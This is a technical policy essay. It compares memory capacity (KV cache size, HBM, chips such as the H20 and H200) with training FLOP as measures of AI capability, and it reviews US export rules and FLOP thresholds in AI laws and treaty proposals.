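NVIDIA's H200 is a version of the H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. V3's weights, nearly all of them in experts, take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits, which leaves 457 for everything else. A reasoning trace (the chain of steps a model writes before answering) of 30,000 tokens needs 2.1 gigabytes of cache, so the server has room for roughly 215 such traces at once.

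The real number could be lower than 215, because working data, communication buffers and gaps left by memory allocation also take up space. Older serving software reserved room for the longest possible output at the start of each request, which wasted 60–80% of the cache memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026), a survey from Dell Technologies, reports that systems that allocate small blocks as the text grows waste less than 4%. The real number could also be higher, because 215 assumes that every trace has reached its full length. If the traces are at random points between start and finish, the average one is half as long and about 430 fit.

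The same server would hold fewer traces for Llama 3.1 405B, even though its weights are smaller. The weights take up 405 gigabytes at 8 bits and leave 723 gigabytes free, but each 30,000-token trace needs 15.5 gigabytes, so only 46 fit.

Longer traces shrink V3's batch in proportion. The next table shows the batch size when traces of different lengths fill the server. The last column divides the batch size by the time it takes to read everything in memory once, at the eight chips' combined bandwidth of 38.4 terabytes per second. This is an upper limit that leaves out network delays.

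| Trace length (tokens) | Cache per trace | Traces that fit | Tokens per routed expert | Output limit (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.2 GB | 2,170 | 68 | 74,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 GB | 650 | 20 | 22,000 |
| 30,000 | 2.1 GB | 215 | 7 | 7,300 |
| 100,000 | 7.0 GB | 65 | 2 | 2,200 |

Each step produces one token per trace and takes just under 30 milliseconds in every row, because the memory is always full. When traces are ten times as long, about a tenth as many fit in memory, so the server's output falls to about a tenth. Each expert also processes a tenth as many tokens each time the chips read its weights. An operator who wants long traces and high output has to add memory, even if most of the arithmetic units are idle.

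### Longer text and arithmetic per byte

Conversations in a batch share each read of the weights but not the reads of their caches, and Singh works out the consequences for dense GQA models. With W for the bytes of weights, K for the bytes of cache in one conversation, B for the batch size, N for the number of parameters and A for the operations that attention performs on one conversation's cache, the arithmetic intensity of a decode step is

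$$\frac{B(2N + A)}{W + BK}$$

In short conversations, A and K are close to zero and the intensity rises with batch size. As conversations get longer, BK outgrows W and the intensity approaches A/K, which does not depend on batch size. In a GQA model, A/K depends on how many query heads share each key-value head and how many bytes each number takes up. For Llama 3 70B, which has eight query heads per key-value head and uses 16-bit numbers, A/K is 8 operations per byte.

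At a batch of 32, Llama 3 70B performs about 30 operations per byte when each conversation is 1,000 tokens long, 15 at 30,000 tokens, and 11 at 100,000. All three are well below the H100's balance point of 295 at 16 bits. Larger batches don't help much, since at 128,000 tokens no batch size gets the model above 11.3 operations per byte.

Batching also shortens the context length at which the cache overtakes the weights as the main source of memory traffic. That length is about 427,000 tokens for one user, 13,400 at a batch of 32, and 1,700 at a batch of 256, which is shorter than many ordinary chats.

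Singh derives these limits for GQA only, and they don't apply to V3. All 128 query heads in a V3 layer use the same compressed entry, so attention does much more arithmetic on each byte it reads. The same calculation gives about 240 operations per byte, close to the H100's balance point. Longer traces harm V3 mostly by shrinking the batch and leaving experts underused.

### How long answers and sessions have become

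The first reasoning models wrote much longer outputs than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that, in the group's own benchmark runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning on its extended thinking mode multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, for a combined factor of 20 to 60. At that rate, an answer that once took 1,000 tokens would take 20,000 to 60,000, and its cache on V3 would grow from 70 megabytes to between 1.4 and 4.2 gigabytes.

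Since then, models have needed fewer tokens to reach a given score. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post on Epoch AI's data, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level mathematics problems. At high reasoning effort, o4-mini (April 2025) wrote 43 million tokens and solved about 27% of the problems. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) solved the same share at low effort with 5 million tokens.

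These findings are compatible because the first compares models with thinking turned off and on, while the second holds the score fixed. A developer whose model needs a ninth of the tokens for an old problem can serve more users with the same memory, or set the model to think longer about harder problems. The extra thinking may or may not make a model more capable, but users and operators partly control the length of a trace, so a measure based on memory would change with their choices.

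Much of the growth since 2025 has come from agents, which work through a task over many rounds of calling tools and reading the results. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models as coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, the agents used 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem.

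Those ratios greatly overstate the growth in memory, because most of the tokens are repeats. The agent resends its whole history to the model in every round, and the count includes all of it each time. In a session of 50 rounds that each add 2,000 tokens, the model receives about 2.5 million input tokens in total, but the history is only 100,000 tokens long at the end. The cache holds those 100,000 tokens, which take up 7 gigabytes on V3. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study that reviews the research on agents' token use, likewise finds that accumulated context and cache reads, not newly written output, account for most of the tokens and most of the cost.

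Agents' sessions are still long compared with chats. In early 2025 the average output token in DeepSeek's service had about 5,000 tokens before it, a twentieth of the length in this example. Inputs have also grown faster than answers in general use. Antoine Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic* describes a usage study in which the average prompt became roughly four times as long. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a September 2026 model, DeepSeek says it redesigned its attention because long-running agents have made its workloads "increasingly input-heavy".

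An operator can't easily plan for this growth for individual tasks. Bai and colleagues found that one run of a task could use up to 30 times as many total tokens as another, although the longest of four runs typically used about twice as many as the shortest. When asked to predict their own token use before starting, the models consistently guessed too low, and their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use.

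### Parallel attempts and shared prompts

A model can also spend more tokens on a problem by making many independent attempts, after which the system picks the best one or takes a majority vote. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this parallel scaling and distinguishes it from sequential scaling, in which a model extends a single line of reasoning.

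All the attempts begin with the same prompt. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so the attempts can share one copy of the prompt's entries. Once two attempts differ by a single word, they need separate entries from that word on, even where their wording matches again.

Suppose V3 receives a 10,000-token prompt and makes four attempts of 30,000 tokens each. One attempt would need a cache of 40,000 tokens, or 2.8 gigabytes. Four attempts at once, sharing one copy of the prompt, would need 130,000 tokens, or 9.1 gigabytes. If the software kept a separate copy of the prompt for each attempt, the cache would take 11.2 gigabytes. Sharing saves a larger fraction of the memory when the prompt is long and the attempts are short. Singh points out that sharing saves space but not bandwidth, since the model still has to read the prompt's entries for every token it writes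 in each attempt.

A single chain of 120,000 tokens would end with the same 9.1-gigabyte cache as the four attempts together, but generating it would involve reading much more cached data. The average token in the long chain has 70,000 tokens before it, compared with 25,000 in the four shorter attempts. The operator can also run the separate attempts one after another, clearing the cache each time, and never need more than 2.8 gigabytes. A long chain has to keep its whole cache until it finishes. The same amount of reasoning can therefore need different amounts of memory, even for one model working on one problem.

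### How attention design changes the size

Thinking length determines how many tokens the cache has to cover, and the attention design determines how many bytes each token takes up. Developers have greatly changed the number of bytes per token. The table compares the two models above with recent open-weight models. The figures for the newer models come from Sebastian Raschka's calculations and his *LLM Architecture Gallery*, and all assume 16-bit numbers.

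| Model | Weights released | Cache per token | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 516 KB | 68 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.8 KB | 1.3 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 3.2 KB | 0.4 GB |
| Meta's 816-billion-parameter model | October 2026 | 254 KB | 33 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 83 KB | 11 GB |
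| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 34 KB | 4.4 GB |
| Tencent Hy4 | November 2026 | 95 KB | 12.5 GB |

The figure for Meta's model is too high for long texts, because 46 of its 62 layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and the software can delete those layers' older entries. If all the layers store equally large entries, the cache grows by only about 66 KB per token beyond that window, which would reduce its size at 131,072 tokens to around 9 gigabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro saves memory in a similar way, with 69 of its 93 layers keeping a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for each token.

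Mistral Large 4's attention method saves time more than memory. For each new token, the model selects the 2,048 earlier tokens that score highest and runs attention only on those. It still has to store entries for the full history, because a different set may be relevant to the next token.

DeepSeek has gone furthest in shrinking the cache. In V4-Pro, about half the layers merge every four tokens into one entry, and the rest merge every 128. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the cache for a text of a million tokens is a tenth the size of the previous model's. V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers, so four caches serve nearly the whole model, and it stores each number in about 4 bits. In practice, each token takes up 890 bytes instead of the 3.2 KB in the table. DeepSeek calculates that its first language model used 437 times as much. Both V4 figures exclude a small store of recent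 tokens, which doesn't grow with the text.

A developer can compress the cache and still improve the model in the same generation. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash while needing about a quarter as much cache. V4.1-Flash is also larger and was trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the smaller cache by itself makes a model worse.

Operators can also shrink a cache after training, but with more risk. Singh surveys methods that store keys and values in fewer bits and methods that delete entries that seem unimportant. Simple low-bit methods lose quality quickly below 4 bits. Deletion can fail abruptly on tasks that depend on one particular earlier passage, such as a long calculation.

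Idle caches, such as an agent's while it waits for a tool, can move to ordinary memory or disk, as DeepSeek's do. But a model can't generate text at full speed from a cache stored there, because the link to the chip has about a fiftieth of the bandwidth of an H100's own memory.

If each token took 890 bytes, as in V4.1-Flash, instead of V3's 70,272, the 457 gigabytes free on the eight-H200 server would hold about 17,000 traces of 30,000 tokens instead of 215. A million-token context in V4.1-Flash takes 0.9 gigabytes, less than half of what V3 needs for a 30,000-token trace. Estimating how long a model has been reasoning from the size of its cache therefore requires knowing how its attention works.

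## The case that memory is the better measure of capability

One view is that the memory a country or company has for running AI models is a better measure of what it can do with AI than the FLOP used to train them. On this view, developers now get more out of AI largely by running models for longer and in greater numbers, and memory limits how much they can run, so training FLOP misses most of their capability.

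A model that anyone can download illustrates the last step. Suppose two firms both use DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A server with eight H200s can hold about 215 reasoning traces of 30,000 tokens in memory, so a firm with one server can pursue about 215 lines of reasoning at once, while a firm with a thousand servers can pursue about 215,000. If the two were racing to design a better AI model, most people would expect the second firm to win, even though both firms' model has the same training FLOP.

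### Somala's argument

Venkat Somala, who had worked for the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave the fullest version of this argument in *Ban the H20* (2025), a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Somala wrote that the capacity to run models had become "a primary determinant of the speed and trajectory of AI innovation".

Somala's first reason is that reasoning models tend to do better the more they think, though how far thinking can replace training is disputed. Their answers can also be used to train the next model, which then produces better training data. Agents need a model running the whole time they work, not just once per question. Automated researchers, AI systems that propose and test ways to improve AI, can explore more ideas when more of them run in parallel. Somala grants that automated researchers also need training compute to run the experiments they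 propose.

With long conversations, an operator tends to run out of memory before arithmetic capacity. Somala reports that chips use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training. The imbalance is growing, because by Somala's figures arithmetic speed has increased about 3-fold every two years, and memory capacity and bandwidth only about 1.6-fold. Over six years, those rates would make arithmetic about 27 times as fast and memory only about 4 times as large and fast.

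If memory is the limit, old chips remain more useful than their arithmetic speed alone would indicate. A chip two years behind would have a third of the newest chip's arithmetic speed but 63% of its memory bandwidth. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old delivers 60–70% of a current chip's performance when running models. China bought large stocks of older NVIDIA chips before US export controls covered them, and a count based on arithmetic speed would give those chips little weight.

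### The H20

Somala's main example is the H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to stay within US limits on arithmetic speed. The table compares it with the H100, which the US did not allow NVIDIA to sell to China. The figure for the H100's arithmetic speed comes from *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI hardware, and the H20's comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that made a similar case in April 2025.

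| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 148 | 15% |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 119% |
| Balance point at 16 bits (operations per byte) | 295 | 37 | 13% |

Somala says the H20 has 20% higher peak output than the H100 and, at low batch sizes, 25% less delay between tokens. The Institute for Progress also calls it 20% faster at running models. A 20% gain is about what one would expect from the two chips' bandwidth if memory limits the task. By Somala's 10% figure, this work would use only 99 trillion FLOP/s of the H100's arithmetic. The H20 can do 148 trillion, so its lower arithmetic speed might not matter here, because the H100's extra capacity would have sat idle.

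How often that holds depends on conversation length. The next table gives upper limits on the output of two eight-chip servers, one of each kind, when conversations of a given length fill the memory. Both servers run a dense model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, whose cache grows by 328 KB per token. The limits don't account for network delays.

| Tokens per conversation | Conversations, H100 server | Conversations, H20 server | Tokens per second, H100 server | Tokens per second, H20 server |
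|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,739 | 2,130 | 73,000 | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 173 | 213 | 7,300 | 8,900 |
| 30,000 | 57 | 71 | 2,400 | 3,000 |

For short chats, the H100 server produces over four times as much as the H20 server, because the batch is large enough to use its extra arithmetic capacity. Their output is equal at around 5,000 tokens, and beyond that the H20 server produces about a fifth more. So for this model, the 20% claim is right about long reasoning but badly wrong about short chats. Since the uses Somala thinks matter most (reasoning, agents and automated research) all involve long contexts, the result supports the argument fairly well.

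It doesn't carry over to DeepSeek's models, even though they were the main reason people worried about the H20. Somala notes that DeepSeek's compressed cache shifts short and medium-length work back toward being limited by arithmetic, but says that long contexts remain limited by memory, which wrongly assumes that the arithmetic per token stays constant as the text grows. Attention does additional arithmetic for each earlier token, and V3's attention performs about 240 operations on each byte of cache it reads. This is slightly below the H100's balance point but more than six times the H20's. To work through one terabyte of V3's cache, an H100 needs about 0.3 seconds, mostly to read it, and an H20 needs about 1.6 seconds, mostly for arithmetic. The H20 is therefore over five times slower at the part of the work that grows with length.

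LMSYS's measurements on DeepSeek models support the same conclusion, although the conditions differed. Each H100 server in its large-scale setup produced about four times as many tokens per second as its H20 server.

Measured in H100 equivalents, a stock of H20s is about eight times as large by memory capacity as by arithmetic speed. By April 2025, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. The order equals about 1.56 million H100s in memory capacity but only about 195,000 in arithmetic speed. The Institute for Progress described it as over six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips and then the largest in the world. That comparison counts chips, but Colossus used H100s, which are faster, so the whole order had about the same total arithmetic speed as Colossus.

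### Memory as a limit on chip production

Another reason to watch memory is that it may determine how many AI chips a country can make. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, compare an AI chip to a factory in which HBM is both the stockroom and the conveyor belt. A chipmaker limited to an older generation of HBM makes an inferior product however fast its processors are. HBM also accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip, and three companies, two South Korean and one American, make 97% of it.

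The US restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Grunewald and Akula report that Chinese firms, which had warning, stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. They estimate that Chinese manufacturers could make enough memory in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, which they expect to fall far short of demand.

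Both numbers are rough, and the article describes the second as such. The estimate for 2026 starts from 7 million memory "dies", eight stacks per chip and a 70% success rate in packaging. Those figures give 600,000 chips only if each "die" is a complete stack, but a stack contains several dies. If the 7 million are individual dies, the number of chips would be several times smaller. The stockpile figure does not account for packaging losses, and at the same 70% success rate it would be about 1.1 million chips.

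If HBM is the scarcest part, a country's supply of it limits both the arithmetic it can do and the models it can run, because a processor is useless without memory. Memory would then be a good indicator of its whole AI hardware base. But this works only where memory is the bottleneck. Designers also choose how many stacks to put on each chip, so the same quantity of HBM can support very different amounts of training. The H20, for example, has more memory than an H100 but about a seventh of the arithmetic throughput.

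### Replacing training FLOP or adding to it

People in this debate tend to conflate two claims. The strong claim is that memory should replace training FLOP as the measure of AI capability. The weak claim is that we should measure memory as well, because measuring only arithmetic misses something important.

Somala's reasoning leans toward the strong claim, but the resulting recommendation is only to restrict the H20. The Institute for Progress explicitly makes the weak claim. It proposed either restricting data-center chips whose HBM would need a license if sold separately, or adding memory bandwidth to the arithmetic measures already in US rules. In a footnote to its analysis, it says H100s are "much better" than H20s for pre-training.

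That footnote is enough to refute the strong claim as a way of ranking chips. The H20 has more memory capacity and bandwidth than the H100, so either measure would rank a country with a million H20s above one with a million H100s. Yet the country with H100s could do almost seven times as much arithmetic, serve far more short chats, and run V3 faster at long contexts. The weak claim still holds, because a regulator looking only at arithmetic would rate the H20 at 15% of an H100 and miss that it can outperform the H100 at long reasoning with some models.

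Part of Somala's case also counts against any measure based on hardware alone. Somala says DeepSeek's R1 costs about a twenty-seventh as much to run as OpenAI's o1, and argues that a 30-fold efficiency advantage would let China run twice as much AI as the US on a fifteenth of the hardware. OpenAI doesn't publish its costs, so the comparison is probably between prices, which include profit. DeepSeek has also published its methods, so American companies can copy them. But if software could give one country even a fraction of that advantage, comparing two countries' memory would be a poor guide to how much AI each could run.

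### US export rules

US officials have acted on the weak claim. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how, until April 2025, the rules for chips used total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. A separate rule covered HBM stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. An exporter therefore needed a license to send HBM to China by itself, but not to send it attached to an H20. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 2,400, compared with about 15,800 for the H100.

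The government closed this gap on April 9, 2025. According to an NVIDIA filing, the government required a license to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Intel told customers a chip would need a license if it had at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 of both together. The H20 has 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, nearly three times the memory limit.

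A chip could now need a license because of its memory bandwidth alone. This is the closest US policy has come to the strong claim, but the limits on arithmetic stayed in place. The government's stated reason also involved arithmetic. It was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and US rules define a supercomputer by its FLOP/s within a given volume.

The requirement cut sales sharply. NVIDIA had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending that April. In late July the Trump administration signaled that it might allow sales again as part of a trade truce (Fortune, 2025), and in August it granted some licenses. NVIDIA earned about $60 million in H20 revenue under those licenses, according to its next annual filing.

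In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, set explicit limits on both quantities. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider an application to export a chip to China case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse it, if the chip has

- a TPP below 21,000, and
- total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

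HBM is a type of DRAM. The total includes all the DRAM a chip can access, except memory it accesses through links that already count as interconnect. A chip has to pass both tests, and the exporter has to meet further conditions on supply, security and independent testing.

NVIDIA's H200, which BIS names as an example, is below both limits. Its arithmetic speed is about the same as the H100's, so its TPP is about 75% of the limit, and its bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is about 74%. It has more memory bandwidth than the H20 and almost seven times the arithmetic speed. Nine months earlier, the government had treated the H20 as too risky to sell without a license. H200s still need a license, but the change is hard to explain as a new judgment about which quantity tracks capability. Grunewald and Akula attribute the decision to allow H200 sales partly to a wish to compete with Huawei.

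By May 2026 the US had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). A further rule took effect in November. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, wherever the data centers are, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

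The April 2025 and January 2026 tests rate chips, not models, so they only indirectly support memory as a measure of a model's capability. An H20 has the same bandwidth whatever model it runs. The arithmetic test doesn't measure training FLOP either, since TPP is based on a chip's speed. The case for memory also depends heavily on memory capacity, which determines how many long traces fit, but the January rule only requires exporters to report capacity and sets no limit on it.

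The same is true of a proposal from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), in an August 2025 letter to the Secretary of Commerce. Moolenaar wanted to let US firms sell China chips only slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, judged by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. He also proposed capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's, but didn't explain how to add up different kinds of chip. A million H20s would count toward the cap as about 150,000 H100s if officials measured arithmetic performance, and as 1.2 million if they measured memory capacity.

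Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends thresholds for groups of chips based on memory as well as computing speed, since a cluster's memory limits the size of the model it can train. Memory is a much looser limit than computing speed. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) estimates that tens to hundreds of current chips could hold everything needed to train Llama 3.1 405B, but that finishing within 60 days would take thousands to tens of thousands. If 10,000 chips could do it in 60 days, 100 chips with enough memory would need about 16 years.

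## The case that training FLOP tracks capability and memory tracks deployment

On the opposing view, training FLOP indicates how capable a model is, and memory indicates how many conversations an operator can run with it at once. A thousand servers running DeepSeek-V3 do a thousand times the work of one, but they are no better at any single problem, except for any gain from making more attempts at it. People who hold this view can accept that training FLOP is only a rough guide to capability, as long as memory is a rougher one.

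### Why Heim and Koessler chose training FLOP

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training FLOP as their first filter for AI models because it correlates with risk. More training FLOP lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text, in a regular way described by formulas called scaling laws. Models with lower loss usually do better at real tasks. More capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and tend to rely on them more. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call training FLOP a "very crude proxy for risk".

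The relationship between loss and ability is especially uneven. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early models scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, then scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² training FLOP.

The other reasons for using training FLOP are practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it from chip use without seeing the model's design or data. Cutting it generally makes the model worse, so developers have little incentive to game the measure. Training also costs more as FLOP rises, so a high FLOP threshold spares small developers. At an optimistic rental price for H100s, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

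Training FLOP is easy to measure, though not exactly. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models trained on NVIDIA's B200 chips, estimates training FLOP from hardware use. For the larger model, it compares a total that assumes the chips ran at a flat 30% of peak speed with one that uses the fractions of peak speed measured during the smaller model's training. The second total is 2.2 times as high. Heim and Koessler report that the training FLOP of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a 2.2-fold error equals about seven months of growth.

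Heim and Koessler rate training FLOP's correlation with risk as medium. They rate the correlation for loss and capability evaluations as medium to high, but these measures come too late to serve as a first filter.

Their list omits memory but includes parameter count and the number of users, two metrics that memory largely combines. They rate parameter count low to medium, partly because a mixture-of-experts design can add many parameters without necessarily making a model more capable. The number of users correlates strongly with some risks, such as accidents, but not with others, such as the theft of a model before its release.

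Another reason they give for ignoring parameter count is that training FLOP already reflects it. That holds for a given architecture, as they say, but not between architectures. Kimi K2, for instance, has more parameters than V3 but used less pre-training FLOP. If idle experts make a model better, training FLOP misses some of the benefit.

The limitation Heim and Koessler discuss most is that models can improve after pre-training. Fine-tuning and similar methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training FLOP would, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost. They suggest leaving a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. In 2024 they didn't expect such methods to let a model overtake one with orders of magnitude more pre-training, but they acknowledged that pre-training might become less important. Reinforcement learning has since made that a more serious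 possibility.

### How well training FLOP predicts ability

Training FLOP accounted for most of the frontier performance that Mertens and colleagues studied, largely because it had grown so much. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period, used nearly 5,000 times as much training FLOP as Llama 2 70B, the best in the first. Over the same period, improvements in methods shared across the industry had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in training FLOP. They estimate that a model scoring 50% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark would score about 69% with ten times the training FLOP.

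The relation is much less stable away from the frontier. Among major developers, the training FLOP needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell about 50-fold during the study. On a harder mathematics benchmark, efficiency varied even more among models from the same developer than it did on MMLU-Pro, with a 186-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Training FLOP may therefore be a better guide to how capable a model can be than to how capable it is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how high the best models score for a given amount of pre-training FLOP. Scores vary substantially among models with similar FLOP because developers do different things after pre-training.

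The ceiling also rises over time. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training FLOP of Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well. The paper also estimates that the FLOP needed for a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year, but individual estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as "quite unreliable". Even at twofold a year, the best model just under a fixed threshold would improve considerably within a few years.

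These results support training FLOP as a fair guide to the highest capability a developer can achieve at a given time. They don't show whether memory would be a better guide, because none of them includes a comparison between the two.

### Rules and proposals that use training FLOP

Lawmakers have mostly sided with Heim and Koessler. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can change this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps identify which models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

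California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same threshold for New York's law. The governor signed that law in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

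Proposed treaties go further and would ban training above a certain scale. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have banned a run of that size. They also warn that models trained at the limit will become more capable, perhaps much more, as algorithms and data improve. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the limits in this proposal and three others.

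| Rule or proposal | Training FLOP | Effect above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties | In effect from January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked |
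| MIRI's proposed agreement | 10²⁴ | Ban | Proposal |
| Three other treaty proposals | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Ban | Proposals |

Two of the treaty proposals also cap the speed of a computing cluster, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. None of the four sets a limit in bytes of memory.

Where these laws use other measures of size, they keep those measures separate from training FLOP. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's law also has a separate tier for large developers. The EU lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on criteria that include its parameter count and number of business users.

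This is only weak evidence that training FLOP tracks capability, because lawmakers also chose it for convenience. From 2027, California must review its definitions every year. Under the law, reviewers should consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a definition will cover it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler give much the same practical reasons for using training FLOP.

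### Ten thousand H200s and ten thousand H20s

Suppose one company owns 10,000 H200s and another owns 10,000 H20s. The H200s have 1.41 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), enough for 1,250 copies of DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips each. If the company used all of them for training for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform

$$10{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

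| | 10,000 H200s | 10,000 H20s | H20s relative to H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 1.41 PB | 0.96 PB | 68% |
| Eight-chip copies of V3 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 100% |
| 30,000-token traces that fit at once | about 269,000 | about 58,000 | 21% |
| FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 15% |

Someone who knew only that the first company had 1.41 petabytes of memory could infer that it could serve many people, but not how good its model was. All 1,250 copies of V3 are equally capable, and the same memory could hold thousands of copies of a much weaker model.

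The arithmetic figure is more useful to an outsider judging what the company could build. In 90 days the H200s could perform more than nine times the FLOP used to train V3, and they would pass the EU's threshold in 29 days. The H20s would need about 195 days to pass it and more than five years to reach California's.

This is only a limit on what the company could train. A hosting firm might use all 10,000 H200s to run a downloaded copy of V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A model's actual training FLOP is therefore better evidence about that model than the cluster's potential FLOP, which is evidence about the owner's capacity to develop models.

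The H200 and H100 do arithmetic at about the same speed, so comparing them separates memory from arithmetic more cleanly. A company that replaced 10,000 H100s with H200s would raise its total memory by 76%, from 0.80 to 1.41 petabytes, but add almost nothing to the FLOP available for training. It could serve more and longer conversations at once but couldn't pre-train a much better model.

Total memory isn't an exact guide to deployment either. After loading V3's weights, an eight-chip server has 457 gigabytes left for caches with H200s but only 97 with H20s, so the H20 server holds 21% as many traces despite having 68% as much memory. If each copy of V3 ran on 16 chips instead, the H20s would hold about 55% as many traces as the H200s.

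### How much memory pre-training needs

Pre-training needs memory too, but usually less than a training cluster has. A common recipe keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight the model computes with
- 2 bytes for the latest correction to it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past corrections, which determine how far to adjust the weight

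For V3's 671 billion parameters, that comes to about 10.7 terabytes. DeepSeek stored some of these numbers in fewer bits and others in more, so its total was closer to 9 terabytes. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with 80 gigabytes each, or 164 terabytes. The training state therefore took about 6% of the cluster's memory.

Some of the remaining memory held intermediate results, which the chips have to store until the backward pass uses them, and some chips also held duplicate weights. Developers can reduce some of this memory use by processing less text at a time, or by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed, which takes extra arithmetic.

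DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s mainly to finish sooner. About 134 H800s have 10.7 terabytes of memory between them. At 40% of peak speed, training would take about 47 days on 2,048 chips and about two years on 134, even if the smaller cluster had enough memory for everything else.

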